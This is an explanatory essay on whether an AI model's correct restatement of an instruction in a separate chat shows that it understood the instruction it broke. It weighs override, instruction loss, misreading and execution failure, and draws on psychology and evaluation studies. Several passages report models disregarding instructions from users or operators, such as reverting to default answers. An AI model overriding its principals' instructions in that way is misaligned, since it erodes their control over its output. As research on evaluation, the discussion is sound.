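# Does a correct restatement in a separate query show that a language model understood the instruction it failed to follow?

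## What a correct restatement is taken to show

When a language model breaks a written instruction, such as to answer in French or stay under a hundred words, whoever built or bought the system wants to know why. One quick check is to ask the model in a new chat what the instruction requires. If it answers correctly, they may conclude that it understood the instruction but did something else. People call this diagnosis an override.

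Suppose a user gives a language model a prompt that opens with "Reply in one sentence, no bullet points", continues with a thirty-page bridge inspection report, much of it in bulleted lists, and ends with "What are the main defects?" The model answers with five bullet points. The user then opens a new chat, pastes in only the opening line and asks what it requires. The model correctly replies that the answer must be a single sentence and must not contain a bulleted list.

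The failing run is the generation that produced the five bullet points. In a restatement test, someone asks a model what an instruction requires and scores the answer. The user ran this test as a separate query, meaning in a fresh context without the rest of the failing run's input (here, the bridge report and the question about it).

### The inference in premises

Written out, the reasoning from the correct restatement to the diagnosis runs as follows.

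1. The prompt contained the instruction, and the output violated it.
2. In a separate query, the model stated correctly what the instruction requires.
3. If the model can state the requirement in a separate query, then the failing run also contained a correct representation of it, available at the moment when the model produced its output.
4. So the model understood the instruction in the failing run.
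5. A model that understood an instruction and still violated it must have followed some stronger tendency.
6. So the failure was an override.

Anyone with the two transcripts can check premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is the weak one, because it applies a finding about one computation to another that nobody has examined. Premise 5 also has a gap, since a model might understand a request but lack the skill to fulfil it. Readers are more likely to notice that gap than the one in premise 3, which is usually left unstated.

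Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) state a well-known version of this conclusion in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*. They altered familiar mathematics problems and puzzles so that the usual solution no longer applied, and found that models trained to reason at length often went back to it anyway. They write that "even when the conditions are fully understood, the model will override them". To assess understanding, they had another language model judge whether the opening paragraphs of the written reasoning reflected the altered conditions. That evidence at least comes from the run that failed, whereas a correct restatement in a separate query gives much weaker support for the same conclusion.

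### How a model produces an answer

Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the two queries have in common, and for that a little mechanics is necessary.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is the whole sequence of tokens that the model has to continue: the opening line, the bridge report, the question, and whatever part of the answer already exists. One computation through the network, a forward pass, turns the context into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, its probability is

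p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all tokens u in the vocabulary.

The program then picks one token, either by sampling at random according to these probabilities or by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It appends the token to the context and runs the next forward pass, so the first token of the answer strongly affects what follows. If that first token is a bullet mark, the most likely continuation is a list.

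To get from the context to the scores, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. If the failing run contained a representation of "no bullet points" before the model had written anything, it could only have been in these activations. Attention lets the computation at one token use the activations at earlier tokens. When the model is about to write the first token of its answer about the bridge, the rule is about twenty thousand tokens back. The rule can affect that first token only to the extent that attention carries information about it forward, either directly or through the tokens in between.

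In the new chat, the weights are the same as before; these are the numbers that training fixed. The program computes the activations afresh from the new context, and nothing from the failing run enters into them. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook, head one of their sections "LLMs are Memory-less Functions". Where a chat product does seem to remember, the cause lies in what the textbook calls the harness, the code around the model that constructs prompts and manages state, and which can put earlier text back into the context. A tester who wants a true separate query has to switch such features off. (Some providers store computed activations and reuse them when two queries begin with identical text, but that matters for questions asked inside the original context.)

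The two queries share the model's weights and the wording of one line, but almost nothing else. In the new chat, the rule makes up almost the entire input, the user asks about it directly, and the model has to describe it. In the failing run, the rule was one line before thirty pages of text, the user asked about a bridge, and the model had to follow the rule while doing something else.

The surrounding text can also change how a sentence should be interpreted. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes an assistant that has been told not to share project details outside the company. Its inbox contains an email from an outsider asking when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the outsider's question is material to report. If the user has asked the assistant to respond to new emails, the same question is a request for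 action that conflicts with the assistant's orders. A model could interpret the email correctly on its own and still misinterpret it in the inbox. The same could happen with the line about bullet points.

### Four explanations of the same bullet points

A model's default response is the one that training makes likely in a given situation, regardless of the instruction. When the model is asked about several defects in a report full of lists, its default response is a list.

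Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, measured how strongly a default response can persist. They gave Qwen3.5 models of several sizes multiple-choice questions and told them to select an incorrect option. They then counted how often each model still picked the correct option on questions it had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction. On a set of reading-comprehension questions for middle-school pupils, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so in 95.72 per cent of cases, and the model with 27 billion parameters in 4.15 per cent. The small model could answer these questions, but the rates don't show whether it misread "incorrect" or understood the word and picked the correct option anyway.

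The five bullet points about the bridge leave open even more. At least four different histories could lie behind them.

In a comprehension failure, the model never forms a correct representation of the instruction during the failing run. Suppose the inspection report contains a form with spaces for the inspectors' replies. By the time the question arrives, the model may be treating "Reply in one sentence, no bullet points" as a note on how to fill in that form. Its activations never represent the line as a limit on the answer about the bridge. The new chat contains no form to cause this misreading, so the model restates the instruction correctly.

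In an instruction loss, the network represents the rule correctly but does not retrieve it when producing the output. The activations at the opening line held the right content, but after thirty pages of other text, attention at the first token of the answer drew on the question and the lists in the report, not on the opening line. The new chat puts the rule right beside the question about it, so answering requires hardly any retrieval.

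An override requires more than either of these. The network must have represented the rule, the rule must have affected the output as the model was producing it, and a competing tendency must have outweighed the rule. In the example, the rule made a bullet mark less probable, but the tendency toward the default response was stronger.

In an execution failure, the model understood the instruction but could not carry it out, and no competing tendency was involved. This seems unlikely in the bridge example because models write single sentences easily, though a model might try to fit eleven defects with their locations and repair dates into one sentence, lose track and fall back on fragments. An execution failure would be the first explanation to suspect if the rule had asked for a sentence of exactly 190 letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models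 have minds, makes the related point that a model takes in "strawberry" as a few multi-letter tokens, so its trouble with the letters resembles a limit of perception more than a limit of thought. Long editing jobs provide clearer cases. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that models overwhelmingly attempted the edits they were instructed to make, but made errors so severe that making the edits and then reversing them did not restore the original documents.

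Suppose, using invented numbers, that a response's first token can only be a bullet mark or the word "The", and that without the instruction the bullet mark's score is higher by 2.94. Softmax then gives the bullet mark a probability of 0.95. In an instruction loss, the difference stays at 2.94, as though the opening line were not there. In an override, the instruction reduces the difference to 0.85, which still gives the bullet mark a probability of 0.70. Both runs will probably produce a list, and the two lists may be identical word for word. The user cannot tell from the output or from the new chat whether the instruction changed the scores.

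Because outputs are sampled, the model will still open with a bullet mark in three runs out of ten if the instruction gives "The" the lead of 0.85. A user who saw one of those three runs would be diagnosing an unlucky draw. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against basing a diagnosis on any single failed test item, since unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer may have caused the failure. It treats such an item as an observation that still needs a diagnosis.

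### Two claims in "it understood"

"The model understood the instruction" can mean that the model is able to understand the instruction, or that it did understand it in the run where it failed to follow it. A correct restatement is good evidence of the ability. Premise 3 makes it evidence about that run, and the shift is easy to miss because "understood" can mean either.

Philosophers and linguists have long distinguished between the two claims. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Noam Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips affect what people say, so performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker. Chomsky also makes a point especially relevant to restatement tests: a speaker who has mastered a grammar may not be able to describe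 its rules. Speakers' reports about their own competence may also be wrong, though he allows that they can be useful evidence.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt the distinction between performance and competence so that it does not presuppose human knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers are quick to doubt that good performance shows competence but slow to doubt that bad performance shows a lack of it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also holds that a system can perform well without competence or badly despite having it.

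A model that breaks the rule about bullet points may still be competent with it, but Millière and Rathkopf list several ways in which a competent system can fail. An enabling condition may be missing. The system may get too little processing, as when a student fails to solve a problem mentally but solves it at once on paper. Or another mechanism may interfere, as when a bilingual child, tested on vocabulary in one language, comes up with words from the other. They also cite networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock), in which a general method for the sums had already formed while memorised answers still spoiled the results. Only interference resembles an override, so showing that the model is competent with the rule and broke it does not establish the override diagnosis.

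*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that nothing in the design or behaviour of current models suggests a distinction between competence and performance like the one in humans. People stumble over sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, and do better with more time or working memory. The paper argues that there is no reason to expect the same of a language model. Millière and Rathkopf reply that this may not hold for at least some systems. They describe an experimental model that repeats its internal computation a variable number of times before it answers, and that moved from the wrong completion of a sentence to the right one as the number of repetitions grew. This dispute is about how closely models resemble human speakers. The two claims in "it understood" require only that one set of weights can produce correct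 behaviour on one input and incorrect behaviour on another.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) locates a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text, and treats its answers to prompts as performance. On that account, the restatement in the new chat is also performance, because the model has succeeded at the task of explaining a rule. A model that can explain a rule may still fail to follow it. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), for example, models that could identify a faulty instruction as faulty still made more errors when they worked under it.

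The older distinction between having a disposition and exercising it fits the case even more closely. Sugar is soluble even when dry, because it would dissolve if put in water. In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle applies this distinction to knowledge when he asks how people can act against what they know to be right. He argues that "know" has two senses, since we use it both of someone who has knowledge without using it and of someone who is using it. A person who is asleep, mad or drunk still has knowledge in a way. Aristotle does not find it strange that someone should act wrongly while not using their knowledge, but he thinks it would be extraordinary to do so while using it.

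Aristotle also considers an argument very close to the restatement test, that people who can state the right principle while acting against it must know it. He answers that their words prove nothing, because a drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they have not yet learned. This is too harsh for the bridge example, where the model restated the line correctly in its own words and it would be unreasonable to deny that it can understand it. The rest of his analysis does carry over. He says that someone may have a general rule in mind but fail to use the fact that a particular thing falls under it. Similarly, a network might represent "no bullet points" correctly but not represent the token it is about to produce as the start of a bullet point.

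A model's ability to understand the instruction is in its weights, which both chats share. Whether it understood the instruction in the failed run depends on that run's activations, and the new chat has its own. A model could also understand an instruction and still not follow it. Aristotle found it surprising that people act against knowledge they are using, but this would not be strange in a network, which adds up many influences on the score of each possible next token. Other influences can narrowly outweigh an instruction that is fully active. Such cases may well be common, but a separate query can't show whether they are.

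### Why the label matters

The right repair depends on the diagnosis. Clearer wording helps with a comprehension failure. For example, "Your answer to my question must be one sentence" would rule out the reading on which the line belongs to the inspectors' form. For an instruction loss, the remedy is to move the rule below the report, next to the question, or repeat it there. If the model cannot carry the instruction out, it needs an easier task, a tool or more computation. Better wording is least likely to help with an override, because the model already understood the instruction. The natural remedies are a change in training or a check on the output before anyone sees it. Wording may still be worth trying, however. Although Jang and colleagues regard the failures they found as overrides, they pair the recurring patterns in the faulty reasoning with hints for the prompt, and propose restating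 the problem automatically to reduce them.

Kariyappa and Suh show that the right fix can vary within a single model. They studied conflicts between a rule from a higher authority, such as the operator of a service, and a later request from a user. They sorted failures by whether the written reasoning missed a relevant instruction, ranked the instructions wrongly, or got both right but was followed by a wrong answer. When the two instructions were close together, one model they tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, mostly ranked them wrongly. With more conversation in between, it increasingly missed the earlier one. Training it on more examples of which instruction takes precedence would help in the short conversations but do little in the long ones.

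In another test by Kariyappa and Suh, the model Gemma-4-31B-IT was instructed at the start to answer only in English, and the last message asked for French. As the number of unrelated exchanges in between grew from one to eight, the share of answers that followed the English-only instruction fell from 61.7 per cent to zero. Over the same range, the model could still say with near-perfect accuracy, when asked, that the two instructions conflicted and that its answer broke the first one. Its answers to these questions therefore cannot have reflected whatever changed in the failing runs. Kariyappa and Suh use this remaining ability in a monitor that reviews each draft and sends it back if it violates a rule. Such a monitor can catch a bad answer whatever caused it, but it adds a step to every query.

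A team that has the resources for that step may not need to know why the bullet points appeared. The cause does matter to a team deciding whether to retrain the model, because if it was an instruction loss, the team could instead move one line of the prompt from above the bridge report to below it.

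## Asking in a separate query

Anyone with an ordinary chat window can run a separate query, so it is usually the first test people try. It can show whether a model can interpret an instruction when its context contains little else. How well it shows this depends on the question asked, and the most obvious question works poorly.

### Choosing the question

A model can answer the obvious question, "What does this instruction say?", by copying. The words "no bullet points" are a few tokens back, and attention can carry them forward into the reply. If the instruction were "Reply in one sentence, no glimmet points", the model could still report that the reply must not contain glimmet points, without understanding the rule. Asking for a paraphrase is somewhat better, but common instructions have common paraphrases, and a model has probably seen "avoid bulleted lists" near "no bullet points" many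 times in training.

A better question is one that only a reader who had understood the rule would answer correctly. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made this idea a formal condition in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They tested whether models could do familiar tasks under altered rules, such as adding two-digit numbers in base 9 when nearly all the arithmetic in their training text is in base 10. A wrong sum could mean that the model couldn't add in base 9, or that it had ignored the stated base and added as usual. To distinguish these, they also gave the models a much simpler task, called a counterfactual comprehension check, with the same description of the rule.

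Write g for the simple task and x′ for its input. The check has to satisfy

g(x′ under the altered rule) ≠ g(x′ under the default rule).

A model still working under the default rule will get the answer wrong if the two rules give different answers. In the base-9 check, the task was to name the next integer. Base 9 has no digit higher than 8, so the number after 18 is 20, whereas in base 10 it is 19. The number after 13 is 14 in both bases, so asking for it doesn't show which base the model is using. But Wu and colleagues wanted models to carry when a digit would exceed 8 and only then, and a few questions like the one about 13 help test this. A model that has noticed only that the numbers are unusual, and carries everywhere, will get them wrong.

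They designed a different check for each task. The table shows three of these checks with example answers, and a comparable question for the rule about bullet points.

| Rule in the prompt | Simple question | Answer under the default | Answer under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers are in base 9 | What comes after 18? | 19 | 20 |
| A variant of Python counts list positions from 1 | Which item is at position 1 of a, b, c? | b | a |
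| Knights and bishops swap their starting squares | Where do White's knights start? | b1 and g1 | c1 and f1 |
| Reply in one sentence, no bullet points | Which reply about the defects should the user get, the tidy list or the long sentence? | the list | the sentence |

The last question works only if the list is better than the single sentence in every respect except following the rule. If the sentence is also clearer and more complete, a model that doesn't take the rule into account will choose it too. The tester therefore has to write a good list and a rather clumsy sentence.

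Wu and colleagues caution that their checks test a surface understanding of the altered rule, and that they relied on intuition to decide which control task counts as simpler than the main one.

In their standard set-up, the check is a separate query containing the description of the rule and the simple question. For some tasks, they found it more natural to put the task and the check into one prompt, so that the model answered both in a single generation. In the drawing task, a model had to write code that drew an object upside down or rotated, and also drew a straight line at the top of the canvas. If the line came out flipped or rotated as well, the model had understood the transformation. If the line is flipped but a house beside it is upright, the rule must have affected at least part of the output that broke it, which no separate query could establish. However, the extra request in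 a joint prompt may act as a reminder and change the behaviour under test.

How much the check differs from the task also matters. In the base-9 experiment, both prompts were short and contained the same statement about the base, so they differed in little except the question. In the bridge example from the previous section, thirty pages separate the check from the task.

### Scoring and repeating the test

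The tester should write down the correct answers before running the query, and it helps if a colleague answers the same questions without seeing them. Two careful readers may disagree, for example, about whether clauses joined by semicolons are one sentence. In that case the instruction is ambiguous on that point, and the model's answer is not evidence for or against comprehension.

A model that guesses on questions with two options has a one in sixteen chance of getting four in a row right. A model that tends to pick the first option can get all of them right if the correct reply always comes first, so the order has to vary.

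A single answer is also only one sample. If a model answers n independent samples correctly and makes no mistakes, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate on this question is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 correct answers in a row the bound is 13.9 per cent, and it falls below 5 per cent at about 60. Under greedy decoding, a model will normally return the same answer every time, so repeating the identical query adds no information and the tester has to vary the examples or the wording. The sampling settings and model version should match those of the failing run. Some chat services send different requests to different models, so a new chat may reach a model that did not produce the failure.

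More samples reduce only the uncertainty about the new chat, however, and add no observation of the failing run.

### A passed check and a failed task

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, leading models in 2023, on eleven tasks. On most tasks the models did better than chance under the altered rules, but they did consistently and substantially worse than under the default ones. When a model scores high on the check and low on the task, it is harder to attribute the low score to the model ignoring the altered rule.

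This doesn't establish an override, because an execution failure would produce the same two scores. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models depended at least partly on procedures that work only under the default conditions. A model might correctly represent that the numbers are in base 9 but have no general method for adding them, which would be an execution failure. Or it might have a general method but use the familiar one instead, which would be an override.

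Such gaps can also shrink sharply in larger models, as Farajidizaji and Raina showed with Qwen3.5. A gap measured on GPT-4 in 2023 is therefore a poor guide to how a current model will handle an altered rule. The method is now more useful than the scores, because the condition on the control task is the same for every model.

### Correct definitions and incorrect use

The worry so far has been that a model may understand an instruction in the new chat without having understood it in the failing run. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) make the stronger objection that a correct definition may not show understanding even in the chat where the model gives it.

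They first explain why exams work for people. Nobody can check every haiku that a student might write or judge, so a teacher asks for a definition and a few examples. This is enough because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. For example, a student who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and will also write haikus that are wrong in the same way.

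Formally, let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string it counts as valid and 0 to the others. There is one correct interpretation, f\*, and a set F_h of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of strings such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

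So a person who gets everything in the keystone right must have the correct interpretation. This holds only for interpretations in F_h. If language models can hold interpretations that no person would, a model may agree with f\* on the whole keystone but differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In their opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, failed to rhyme when it had to write in that scheme, and then seemed to recognise that its own words did not rhyme.

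The researchers measured how often this happens by using definitions as keystones. Seven models each defined 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct in 211 of 224 cases (94.2 per cent). When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept by asking it to judge whether an example was a true instance, produce an instance under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not qualify.

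After giving a correct definition, the models failed on 40 per cent of the generation tasks and 40 per cent of the editing tasks. In classification, they misjudged a little more than a quarter of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues report this rate as 0.55. Guessing would be right half the time, so they doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to chance. On generation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate, at 23 per cent, and Qwen2-VL the highest, at 62 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did no better than the average on generation and worse than the average on editing.

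This result raises doubts about using a restatement as evidence of understanding, because "What does the instruction require?" asks for a definition. There are several replies, some stronger than others.

One reply is that using a concept may require a skill that understanding it does not. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that anyone who passes the keystone must be able to use the concept in a concrete instance. That seems too strong for people, since many readers can define iambic pentameter but would struggle to write fourteen lines of it. Some of the failures on generation may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than of understanding. The reply works less well for classification, where a model only has to say yes or no, though some of the error there may come from the labels. For the psychological biases, the examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are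 overreacting. Experts decided which posts showed a bias, and careful readers could disagree about some of them.

Another reply is that the formalism gives each model a single interpretation f, but no single function describes how a model behaves. Its answers depend on the context and on sampling, so it may classify a pair of words as a slant rhyme in one query and deny it in another. Mancoridis and colleagues themselves conclude that the failures reflect incoherence in how models represent concepts, as well as simple misunderstanding. If so, the formal argument describes these models imperfectly. But if a model interprets a concept differently from one context to the next, its answer in one chat is weak evidence about another.

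Instructions vary in how much room they leave for strange interpretations. "No bullet points" covers a narrow range of cases, and half a dozen questions about lists, dashes and numbered steps will cover most of them. "Avoid the sunk cost fallacy" covers an enormous range, and a good definition is weak evidence of how a model will apply the instruction to a given case. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may well be lower now. Whatever the current rates are, a restatement test should include questions that require the model to apply the instruction, since adding them takes little effort. The tester should give those answers more weight than the definition.

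### When one part answers and another part acts

A version of the same inference arises with models that control robots. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested models that receive camera images and a written instruction and control a simulated robot. Many such models separate knowing what to do from doing it, with a vision-language model that processes the images and text and another component that generates the movements. The researchers asked whether failures to follow instructions began in the vision-language model or later.

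Guo and colleagues asked the vision-language part of one robot model, π0.5, 20 questions about a tabletop scene, such as what colour the leftmost bowl was. Even when it answered correctly, the robot did the wrong thing in about half of the episodes. They describe this as a gap between comprehension and execution, which is close to saying that the robot understood and did something else.

The evidence for that reading is thin. The vision-language part answered only three of the 20 questions correctly, and some of those answers may have been luck. Thirteen of the questions asked for a colour, and the objects on the table came in four colours, so guessing would also have produced about three correct answers. The questions were also about the scene rather than the instruction, so a robot could correctly answer which bowl was leftmost and still misunderstand "stack" or miss which object the instruction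 referred to.

A second experiment by Guo and colleagues avoids the problem of luck. They built a robot model on a stronger vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which had answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly. They scored whether the robot went for the right target separately from whether it completed the movement. The robot's target score was 67.9 per cent on arrangements like those in training, but 6.3 per cent when some of the objects changed places and the instruction stayed the same. So the ability to answer questions about the table did not carry over into choosing the right object on it.

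But the 19 correct answers came from the vision-language model before it was trained on robot movements, and such training can erase earlier abilities. To guard against this, the researchers trained further versions with question-answering mixed in, and these did no better on the rearranged tables. Even so, a tester should note whether the questions were asked before or after such training. The model that answered the questions here differed from the one that moved the arm in training as well as task, whereas the separate query and the failing run in the chat example used the same weights.

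### Matching the question to the task

Psychologists have argued for decades about people who can state a rule but don't follow it. The best-known case involves three-year-olds doing the Dimensional Change Card Sort. *The Development of Executive Function in Early Childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) describes the task. A child sees two target cards, such as a blue rabbit and a red boat, and has to sort red rabbits and blue boats. The child first sorts by colour, so a red rabbit goes with the red boat. Then the experimenter says to sort by shape, so a red rabbit now goes with the blue rabbit.

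Most children between three and four keep sorting by the first rule, although the experimenter repeats the new rule on every trial. Zelazo, Frye and Rapus reported in 1996 that these children still answer correctly when the experimenter asks about the new rule, for example "Where do the flowers go in the shape game?" By age five, most children switch rules easily.

Kirkham and Diamond (2003), in *Sorting between theories of perseveration*, hold roughly that the three-year-olds understand the new rule but habit overrides it. They take the child's correct pointing as "convincing evidence of memory" for the rule. When the child then looks at a red rabbit, the feature that mattered in the first game draws the child's attention back, and the child has to inhibit that pull. They also argue that a child is unlikely to remember the rule when asked, forget it a moment later while sorting, and remember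 it again at the next question.

Zelazo and colleagues explain the same behaviour differently. On their account, the child knows both pairs of rules and can use either pair alone, but has not yet combined them under a higher rule of the form "if we are playing the shape game, then …". Which pair the child uses depends on details of the situation, such as how the experimenter phrases the question. The child uses the shape rules when asked about flowers in the shape game, but the colour rules when holding a red rabbit. Both accounts predict the correct answer, so it can't be used to choose between them.

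Munakata and Yerys (2001) argued, as Rennie, Bull and Diamond describe it, that the standard question is easier than the sorting because it contains no conflict. "Where do red things go in the color game?" mentions only a colour, while a card has both a colour and a shape, which point to different places in the new game. So after the children had been playing the shape game, Munakata and Yerys asked them, "Where does the red truck go in the color game?" With this question, which contained as much conflict as the card, the children made errors in their spoken answers too, and the gap between what they said and what they did disappeared.

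Munakata's explanation is that knowledge of a rule varies in strength, so a weak memory of the new rule can be enough for an easy question but not for a hard one. Zelazo and colleagues describe a small neural network that Morton and Munakata built on this principle. The network kept sorting by the old rule, as young children do, when its connections for keeping the current rule active were weak, and it switched to the new rule when they were stronger. Kirkham and Diamond accept that a child's memory may be sufficient without conflict and insufficient with it, but they think the reason is the extra need for inhibition.

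Pasting the opening line into a new chat and asking a language model what it requires is like asking the children where red things go. The new chat contains no bulleted report and no request for a list of defects, so nothing evokes the default response. A correct answer shows that the model can handle the rule when no other response competes with it. The argument from continuity has some force for a child, who has the same memory before and after each card. It has no force for a separate query, because nothing carries over between the two chats.

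A tester can make the question harder in the way that Munakata and Yerys did. Along with the opening line, the tester might paste in a page of the inspection report with five bulleted defects, and ask whether the reply to "What are the main defects?" should begin with a bullet mark or a word. If the model gets the plain question right and this one wrong, we can't sensibly say that it knew the rule and acted against it, since its knowledge fails under the same conditions as its behaviour. If it gets both right and still writes lists, a simple misreading becomes less likely. Adding more of the original input makes the question a closer match to the original task, but once the tester has pasted in everything, it is no longer a separate query.

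Zelazo and colleagues describe an older experiment in which a task that tested knowledge of a rule closely matched one that required acting on it. In 1991, Zelazo and Reznick gave young children a rule about whether things belong inside or outside the house. The children sorted pictures into boxes by this rule in one task, and in the other they only had to say whether each pictured thing was found inside or outside. Both tasks used the same rule and pictures, so only the demand to act differed. Three-year-olds did equally well on both. If their scores had differed, it would have been hard to attribute the difference to the choice of questions.

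Shanks and St. John stated the general requirements in 1994, in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*. They were criticising experiments that claimed to show learning without awareness, in which people improved at a task but could not say what they had learned. Their information criterion requires the questions to be about the information responsible for the improvement. Their sensitivity criterion requires a test of awareness that can detect all the relevant knowledge a person is conscious of. If the questions are about the wrong information or the test is not sensitive enough, people will seem to know less than they do.

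Both criteria apply to restatement tests. To follow the opening line above the bridge report, a model needs to represent that its coming answer must be one sentence. Asking what "one sentence" means tests for different information, so it fails the information criterion. For the sensitivity criterion, the problem is reversed because the test may detect too much. A representation too weak to affect an answer after thirty pages may still be strong enough to produce a correct reply in an empty chat. The restatement test then detects knowledge that the model could not have used in the task, and the difference between the two results looks like an override.

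### Questions about the model's own answers

The question "If you had this report and this instruction, would you use bullet points?" is of a different kind, because it asks the model to predict its own output. Models do not do this reliably, so the question is a poor choice for a tester who wants a closer match.

A researcher can ask a model to choose between two sentences, or can compute the probability that the model gives to each. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, by Hu and Levy, compared these methods on questions about language. The model's answers were generally worse than the direct measurements, and the two agreed less as the question moved further from simple next-word prediction.

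In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether a model's answers reflect anything specific to that model. They studied 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. If a model had some access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this. The models often answered grammar questions correctly, but those answers seem to come from what the models learned about language in general.

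The same caution applies to a model's reply that it would obey the rule about bullet points. The reply may only describe what a good assistant would do. It also doesn't show how probable a bullet mark was in the failing run.

These findings also apply to failed restatements, because a model may follow an instruction well but explain it badly, as native speakers do with their own grammar. For example, a model told to write in the style of three sample letters may match the style closely but describe it poorly in a new chat. Before treating a bad answer as a sign of misunderstanding, a tester can ask the same question about instructions that the model reliably follows. If those answers are also bad, the problem is the question or the model's ability to describe rules.

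### How far one answer should move a diagnosis

A calculation with invented probabilities illustrates how much evidence a separate query can provide. Suppose that, among many failures across different prompts, the model understood the instruction in half of the failing runs. If it understood the instruction in the failing run, it restates it correctly in a new chat with probability 0.98. If it didn't, it still does so with probability 0.90, because many instructions that are hard to interpret in a long document are easy to interpret alone.

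After a correct restatement, the probability that the failing run understood is

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90) = 0.52.

After an incorrect one, it is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 0.17.

The test is much better at detecting a comprehension failure than at ruling one out. The correct restatement barely moved the estimate from one half, while the incorrect one moved it a long way. The user who tried the opening line in a new chat and got a correct reply has therefore learned almost nothing about the run that produced the bullet points. A wrong reply would have made a comprehension failure the leading explanation.

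The first result depends entirely on the figure of 0.90, which could arise as follows. In one out of ten failures of comprehension, the model has a lasting gap, such as not knowing a technical term, and it answers correctly in the new chat only 18 per cent of the time. In the other nine, the surrounding text caused the misreading, and without that text the model answers correctly at its usual rate of 98 per cent. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.90.

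Suppose the tester finds a question that a model with a lasting gap never answers correctly. A correct answer then raises the probability of understanding to only 0.53. Ten correct answers out of ten give the same 0.53, because the first already rules out a lasting gap and the rest cannot distinguish a run that understood the instruction from one that the surrounding text misled. Treating the ten answers as independent evidence about the failing run would wrongly give 0.70.

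The same limit applies in an example without probabilities. Suppose a user puts the same opening line above each of forty inspection reports, and the model writes bullet points for twenty-five and a single sentence for fifteen. The separate query contains only the opening line, so it is identical for all forty reports. Its result can't explain why the model followed the line for some reports and not for others.

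The test may be more informative for other instructions. If half of the failures of comprehension came from lasting gaps, a correct restatement would raise the probability of understanding to 0.63. That share might be realistic for a small model or for a rule containing an obscure legal or technical term. An incorrect restatement is less informative when the instruction is easier to follow than to describe. If the model restates such an instruction correctly 70 per cent of the time when it understood it in the failing run and 60 per cent when it didn't, an incorrect restatement lowers the estimated probability of understanding only from 0.50 to 0.43.

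Even a high probability that the model understood the instruction would not show that the failure was an override. A report on a passed test should therefore claim only that the model can interpret the instruction. For the bridge example, it could read: "In new chats containing only the instruction, the model chose the compliant reply in 58 of 60 trials. It can interpret this instruction when it appears alone. We have not tested whether it did so in the run that failed." If the model had chosen correctly in only 31 of the 60 trials, the report could say that it did no better than guessing even when the instruction appeared alone, and that a comprehension failure is the likely explanation unless the test question was flawed.

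## Asking in the same context as the failure

To ask a same-context question, a tester pastes the entire original input into a new chat and puts the question at the end. In the bridge example, the model would receive the opening line, the thirty-page report, "What are the main defects?" and then "What do the instructions say about the form of your reply?" The tester can also include some or all of the failed answer before the question.

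A developer who logs every request can easily resend the exact input, but a user of a chat product that adds its own text often can't. When the exact input is resent, the question and the failing run share much more than the model's weights.

### What the two runs have in common

Most chat models are decoder-only transformers. Their attention is causal, meaning that the computation at a token can use earlier tokens but never later ones. Write h(i, l) for the activations at token i after layer l. Then

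h(i, l) = F(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1)),

where F stands for the computation in layer l. Before the first layer, each token's activations depend only on the token and its position. After the first layer they depend on tokens 1 to i, and the same is true after every later layer. So if two inputs begin with the same n tokens, the activations at those n tokens are identical, and a question added at the end cannot change them. The only difference is numerical noise, because hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one request to the next. This noise is tiny, though it can tip a near tie between two possible tokens.

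Because of this property, providers can save computation by storing the activations that later tokens will need and reusing them when another query begins with the same text. Kariyappa and Suh designed their monitors to take advantage of this reuse. One monitor asks the same model a question about the same conversation while the model is still generating its main answer. This raised the median response time of Gemma-4-31B-IT by only 17 per cent, from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds.

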